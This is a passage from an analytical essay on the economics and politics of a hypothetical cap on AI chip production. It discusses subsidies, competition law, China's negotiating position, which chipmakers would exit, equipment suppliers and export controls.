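The governments that would have to enforce a chip cap are spending heavily to increase chip production. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in grants for American chip factories, including $6.6 billion for TSMC in Arizona. In 2025 the US government converted Intel's grants into a stake of about 10% in the company. China's state-backed chip fund raised 344 billion yuan in 2024 for its third round of investment.

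European governments had put so much money into their steel mills that they broke the aid rules to protect them. A chip cap would probably give the US government a similar problem with Intel. Intel makes few AI chips, so quotas based on past output would leave it with almost nothing, and Washington would have a financial reason to demand an exception. Other countries would then want exceptions for their own companies.

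State ownership does not always make a government oppose a cap. Taiwan's government owns about 6% of TSMC, and it would earn more with a cap than without one if quotas were free and demand were inelastic. Saudi Arabia has often cut oil output for similar reasons. But an owner wants total output to be small and its own share to be large, which is why OPEC's members cheated.

Taiwan also gets security from TSMC, in addition to dividends. Other countries have a stronger reason to defend the island while they need its chips, and Stratechery proposes letting Chinese companies buy from TSMC so that Beijing has a reason not to attack Taiwan. Taiwan could probably accept a cap that preserved its share of production. A treaty that moved production to the United States or China would threaten its security, and no plausible payment would make up for that.

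Subsidies give governments some leverage over chipmakers' capacity. Companies that took CHIPS Act grants had to agree to limits on expanding advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. These limits were fairly easy to accept because the companies could build the same capacity elsewhere.

### Competition law

Chipmakers could not safely agree on a cap among themselves, even if a government encouraged them. Since the European Court's 2008 ruling on the Irish beef processors, firms in the European Union that want to cut capacity together have to qualify for an exemption by showing that the agreement improves production or promotes progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restrictions are necessary, and that enough competition remains. Chipmakers would struggle to show that keeping chips scarce benefits consumers. They could argue that slower AI development is safer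 for everyone, but this would be a new kind of argument because courts usually apply the test to prices and products.

American law is stricter. In 1940, in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.*, the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support its price. The companies said that officials had known and approved, but the court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. The Defense Production Act lets the president protect some voluntary agreements between companies from competition law. But Congress meant the act to help supply the country's defence, so using it to restrict supply would risk a lawsuit.

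The competition-law exemptions that once covered agreements to limit output were meant for slumps. Japan abolished its recession cartels in 1999. China's competition law still exempts agreements that deal with severe overproduction in a recession, but AI chips are in short supply.

A cap would therefore need legislation that sets the quotas and orders firms to obey. European competition law generally does not hold companies responsible for their conduct when national law leaves them no choice. The state, rather than the companies, would also decide how to divide the market, although companies would still lobby over it.

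### What China would ask for

China would not accept a deal that kept it permanently in second place, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. How bad a fixed ratio would look to Beijing depends on what it expects to happen otherwise. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the computing power installed in the United States with the amount available to Chinese firms:

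| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if China's chip production grows well | Gap in 2030 if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets Chinese firms rent through US cloud companies | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Strictly enforces its controls | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

If a treaty froze the gap at 7 times in 2027, China would do better without the treaty in three of the four cases. It would gain from signing only if it expected both strict American controls and the failure of its own chip industry. Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress, which would make that combination more believable. But Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy short of strict controls is most likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

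Beijing would therefore probably ask for a quota that grew faster than America's, much as developing countries got extra time under the Montreal Protocol. Cash would matter less than it did then. The ozone fund paid China $150 million to stop making CFCs, while in the example, with an elasticity of 0.5, each additional 1% of the world chip quota would be worth about $1.75 billion a year. A larger quota would compensate China generously without a vote in any parliament, but it would also give China more of the chips that Washington wants to keep from it.

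China would also want an end to the ban on selling it EUV machines and easier access to Nvidia's chips. Renting it computing power would be a safer concession for the United States, because American cloud companies could cut off access if China broke the agreement, while a machine already delivered would stay in China. The risk of being cut off would also make rented computing worth less to China, which has been turning down American chips to make its own industry self-reliant.

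## Which chipmakers would leave and who would enter

A cap that lasted for years would also change which companies make leading-edge chips. Economists have studied the order in which firms leave an industry mostly in cases where demand is falling, whereas demand for chips would probably keep growing under a cap. Their work is still useful because it shows what keeps weak producers in business.

### Why a larger firm can be the first to leave

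In the four-firm example, loss-making firms stayed open, each hoping a rival would close. In *Exit*, Ghemawat and Nalebuff (1985) worked out which firm closes first. Their basic model has two firms with one plant each, in a market where demand falls steadily. A plant runs at full capacity or not at all, and each firm knows the other's costs.

Suppose the large plant makes 60 units a year, the small one makes 20, and each unit costs 10 to make. In the first year, the price is 110 minus total output, and the 110 falls by 10 every year after that.

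| Plants open | Price at the start | Years until price falls to cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | 2 |
| Large only | 50 | 4 |
| Small only | 90 | 8 |

The large firm will leave by year 4 at the latest, because after that it would lose money even with the market to itself. If both firms stayed until year 4, the small one would lose 400 from year 2 to year 4, then earn 1,600 on its own by year 8. The small firm can therefore afford to wait. The large firm knows this, so it closes in year 2, as soon as both start losing money.

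Lower costs can help the large firm outlast the small one, but the cost advantage may have to be surprisingly large. In this example, the large firm would leave first even if its plant cost nothing to run, because it could last only until year 5 as the only producer. If the plants made 42 and 38 units, the larger firm would outlast the smaller one if its unit cost were below 6.

Firms that can shrink gradually behave similarly. Ghemawat and Nalebuff's *The Devolution of Declining Industries* (1990) found that large firms cut capacity first and continue until they are as small as their rivals. If removing one unit raises the price by 1, a firm with 59 other units to sell earns 59 more on them, while a firm with 19 others earns only 19 more.

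### What happened in steel, chemicals and cement

Deily (1988), in *The Impact of Firm Characteristics on Plant Closing Decisions*, tested the theory on 49 American steel plants, 21 of which closed or lost most of their capacity between 1977 and 1987. The owner's size did not predict which plants closed or shrank. Five plant characteristics, including size, location and products, correctly predicted the outcome for 86% of the plants. Small plants were more likely to close, as were plants near the coast, which faced more competition from imports. Deily's later paper, *Exit Strategies and Plant-Closing Decisions* (1991), allowed that the owner's size may have had some effect.

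Part of the disagreement comes from treating plant closures and firm exits as the same thing. Lieberman's *Exit from Declining Industries* (1990) looked at 30 chemical products and found that most of the firms that left were small. But among plants of the same size, those owned by large firms with several plants were more likely to close.

British steel foundries fit the theory better. Their output fell from 268,000 tonnes in 1975 to 115,000 in 1983. *Competition and Co-operation* (Baden-Fuller, 1990) reports that the two largest firms made most of the early closures, and that their market share fell from 41% to 24% by 1981. The plants they closed were not the least profitable in the industry. The bank Lazard then tried to organise payments to small firms that would close. In a pilot scheme, the payments were worth about 30% of a year's sales. Few firms came forward. Those with a single plant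 expected closure to cost more than the payment, and their managers would have had no other jobs to go to.

An owner's other businesses seem to affect whether a plant closes. *Exit From Declining Industries and the Case of Steel Castings* found that diversified, financially strong firms were more likely to close British foundries, and Deily's 1988 results tentatively suggest the same for American steel. A specialised firm may keep a bad plant open because closing it could bankrupt the firm.

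Labour agreements and governments can also change the order in which firms leave. Beamer and Lewis (2018) argue in *The Irrational Escalation of Commitment and the Ironic Labor Politics* that pension and severance obligations led American steel managers to keep large, outdated plants. Brainard (1994) shows in a theoretical model in *Last One Out Wins* that governments unable to commit in advance always prolong the life of the local firm, and that tariffs often reverse the order of exit.

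But a state-run cut can still close the less productive plants. In the 1980s Japan's trade ministry negotiated a capacity cut for each cement maker, ranging from nothing to 42%, with side payments to even out the burden. Okazaki, Onishi and Wakamori (2018), in *Excess Capacity and Effectiveness of Policy Interventions*, found that firms scrapped their less productive plants, as they had before the policy. The first cut removed mostly idle capacity. The second removed 10.7 million tons of working capacity, but the remaining plants ran at almost 100% of capacity and firms' markups did not rise.

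Nothing in this evidence suggests that TSMC would leave first, even in a slump. It is the largest contract chipmaker, but it has the best plants and the most customers.

### Staying in business without staying at the leading edge

A cap in a growing market would remove most of the pressure on firms to close. If the 110 in the example rose by 10 a year while quotas held total output at 80, both firms would earn more every year. The scarcity rent would keep an inefficient firm in business as long as it had a quota.

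A chipmaker can, however, stop competing to make the most advanced chips and still survive. GlobalFoundries, an American company, stopped developing its 7-nanometre process in 2018 to concentrate on older kinds of chips. It was the world's fifth-largest contract chipmaker in the second quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *TrendForce：二季度全球前十大晶圆代工厂合计产值接近534.9亿美元 再创新高* (2026).

Chipmakers would drop out mainly because of the cost of developing the next process, which depends little on how many wafers they sell. That quarter, TSMC took in about $40.2 billion and Samsung's contract chipmaking business took in $3.26 billion. If each spent $1 billion a quarter on developing its next process, that would be 2.5% of TSMC's sales and 31% of Samsung's contract sales. If a cap raised wafer prices by a third, Samsung's percentage would fall only to 23%, and the company could not lower it further by selling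 more capped chips.

Samsung could cover this cost from its memory profits, but the steel and foundry evidence suggests that a diversified company may be quicker to give up a weak business. Samsung's contract sales grew by only 1.8% in the quarter, partly because it raised prices. Some of its new orders were for the logic die at the base of a high-bandwidth memory stack, so it has a reason to keep at least some advanced lines.

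Intel has more to lose from a cap because it is only now winning customers. Its contract manufacturing business lost $1.9 billion, Hsiao reported in October (*Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*, 2026). In November Intel announced its first outside customer for 18A, its most advanced process (Rojas, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, 2026). It has also committed to mass production on the next process, 14A, in 2028 (Shilov, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*, 2026). A quota based on past AI chip output would come just before these investments were due to pay off.

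Intel would probably not close, because it makes its own PC and server processors, which a cap on AI chips would not cover, and the US government owns part of it. Brainard's model suggests that the government would keep it open anyway. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up founded in 2022 with heavy state backing, is at greater risk. It planned to begin volume production in 2027, so it has no past output to base a quota on and no older business to support it.

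### Would quotas freeze TSMC's lead?

TSMC's share of world contract chipmaking reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure includes older chips, and TSMC's share of the most advanced logic is higher. Its lead was growing without a cap, so fixed quotas could even stop that growth.

But fixed quotas would also block the most likely way for a rival to catch up, which is to win customers that TSMC cannot fully supply. Customers have stayed with TSMC because moving a design to another company's process takes years and may fail. Stratechery argues that the shortage should persuade them to support Samsung or Intel anyway, since only competition would make TSMC build faster. In a sign of this, *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* (Shilov, 2026) reports that some Intel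 customers are considering buying shares in the company to secure future capacity. Under a cap, a customer that could not get enough AI chips from TSMC could not get more from Intel either, unless Intel had unused quota.

If companies could trade quotas, market shares could change, but not necessarily in the challengers' favour. The company that earned the most from an extra chip could pay the most for the right to make it, and that company would probably be TSMC. Governments could instead reserve part of the total quota for challengers, but they would then have to choose among Intel, Samsung and Rapidus, each of which is backed by a government.

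### Machines and engineers

Equipment makers are more vulnerable to a cap than chipmakers because their sales depend on how fast chipmaking grows. Suppose the world's fabs use 200 machines of one type, each lasting 20 years, and chipmakers want 20% more capacity every year. They buy 40 machines to expand and about 10 to replace old ones. If a cap stops the expansion, orders fall from about 50 to 10, even though every fab keeps running.

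A cap's effect on equipment suppliers would depend on what it counted. A limit on wafer starts would give chipmakers a reason to keep buying newer machines that fit more computing power on each wafer, while a limit on total computing power would not. If sales of new machines fell, ASML would still earn money from servicing existing ones, but small suppliers that make parts for new machines would have less other income. If those suppliers closed, a later expansion would take longer.

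Equipment makers would also have a stronger reason to sell to China. Many important Japanese suppliers already got well over 40% of their revenue there in 2025, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). If these suppliers lost their orders from Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, they would press their governments to relax export controls just when a cap made those controls more important.

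Engineers can also move to chipmakers outside the agreement. Liang Mong-song worked at TSMC and Samsung before he became co-chief executive of SMIC in 2017. Patel and colleagues write that CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, hired engineers from all three leading memory companies. Japan's large firms moved shipyard workers into other industries, but a process engineer who knows how to get more good dies from a wafer is worth most to another chipmaker. The chipmakers still expanding might be outside the agreement.

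### How close China is

SMIC's sales rose 20% in the second quarter of 2026, to more than $3 billion. Its share of world contract chipmaking was 5.4%, close behind Samsung's 5.9%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). However, much of the growth came from chips for PCs, supporting chips for AI servers, and flash memory, so it is weak evidence of progress in making the most advanced chips.

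In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's advanced-process capacity would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to 80,000 in 2027. Huawei was building its own fabs. It had bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, but by 2024 it was the world's fourth-largest buyer. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created to copy foreign machines, had raised $2.8 billion.

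Memory was a tighter limit than logic dies. The same forecast put CXMT's 2026 output of high-bandwidth memory at about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C AI chips, while China could have made enough logic dies for more than 5 million. Huawei had relied on stocks of foreign parts, including 2.9 million dies that TSMC made for it in breach of US export controls.

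China is also trying to build the EUV machines it cannot buy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Volume production would take longer, because a fab needs machines that run reliably day and night.

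### What a higher world price would change

In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, a cap raised the price of an AI chip from $30,000 to $53,300. Suppose a Chinese company can supply the same computing power at a cost of $35,000. It would lose $5,000 on each sale at the original world price but earn $18,300 at the higher one. With the cap in place, it could sell abroad without a subsidy, and banks and private investors would have a reason to finance its next fab.

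A modest amount of outside supply would greatly weaken the cap. If outsiders added 1 million chips to the 7.5 million that members made, they would cancel 40% of the cut in output, and the price would fall to about $41,500, wiping out half of the increase. South Korea's shipyards and memory makers grew in much the same way while Japan was holding back its own.

South Korean firms, however, could buy the equipment they needed, while foreign governments restrict what Chinese chipmakers can buy. A higher price does not help a company that cannot get the memory or machines to make more chips. China's government was also paying for self-sufficiency before anyone proposed a cap, so a cap might add little incentive within China. Buyers in other countries would probably change their behaviour more, since many have had little reason to choose a Huawei chip over one from Nvidia.

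### Do controls hold entrants back or push them forward?

Rhodium Group describes two American camps on export controls. Anthropic and others want to tighten them while the United States has a large lead in computing power. Jensen Huang, the former head of Nvidia, and his allies argue that tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance and that the United States would do better to keep China dependent on American chips.

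The memory shortage is good evidence for the first view. Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. This suggests that the memory controls were working, although Beijing may have thought the other requests were hopeless. The second view also has some support, because Chinese companies are now working on replacements for nearly everything they cannot buy.

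Both views can be right over different periods. Controls seem to have set back China's AI chip production by several years, but they have also created a protected market in which weaker Chinese suppliers can learn. They work best when imposed without warning. Samsung shipped 7 million memory stacks to China in the month between the announcement of the memory controls in December 2024 and the date they took full effect. Long public negotiations over a cap would give Chinese companies far more time to stock up on equipment.

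A cap would also make any failure of the controls more serious. Suppose it began in 2027, with the 12-fold American lead that Rhodium Group expects under strict controls. If the American total then stopped growing while China, outside the cap, doubled its own every year, China would catch up in about three and a half years. China would find it hard to double that fast without foreign equipment, but slower growth would only delay its catching up. A cap that left China out could therefore work for a few years at most.

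### How long a restart would take

If governments lifted a cap, fabs with idle machines could increase output within months. They would need to bring back operators and order more wafers and chemicals, and the first extra wafers would then take months to process and package.

New fabs take much longer to build, two to three years according to TSMC's C.C. Wei. He expected the company's 2026 investment to add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027, and was aiming to increase supply in 2028 and 2029. On the same schedule, if a cap stopped new construction until January 2030, large amounts of new capacity would not arrive until 2032.

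Intel cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity, according to *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). By December 2026 it was planning to spend considerably more on new plant. A company that had also stopped developing new processes would be in a worse position. Intel began its current push for outside customers in 2021 and took five years to sign one for 18A, even though it never stopped making advanced chips of its own.

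The slow restart would be a drawback if governments decided that the cap had been a mistake, but it would help if they mainly feared that a country might suddenly abandon the agreement. In that case, a freeze on new fabs has an advantage over a deep cut in output, because a cut would leave idle machines that the country could switch back on.
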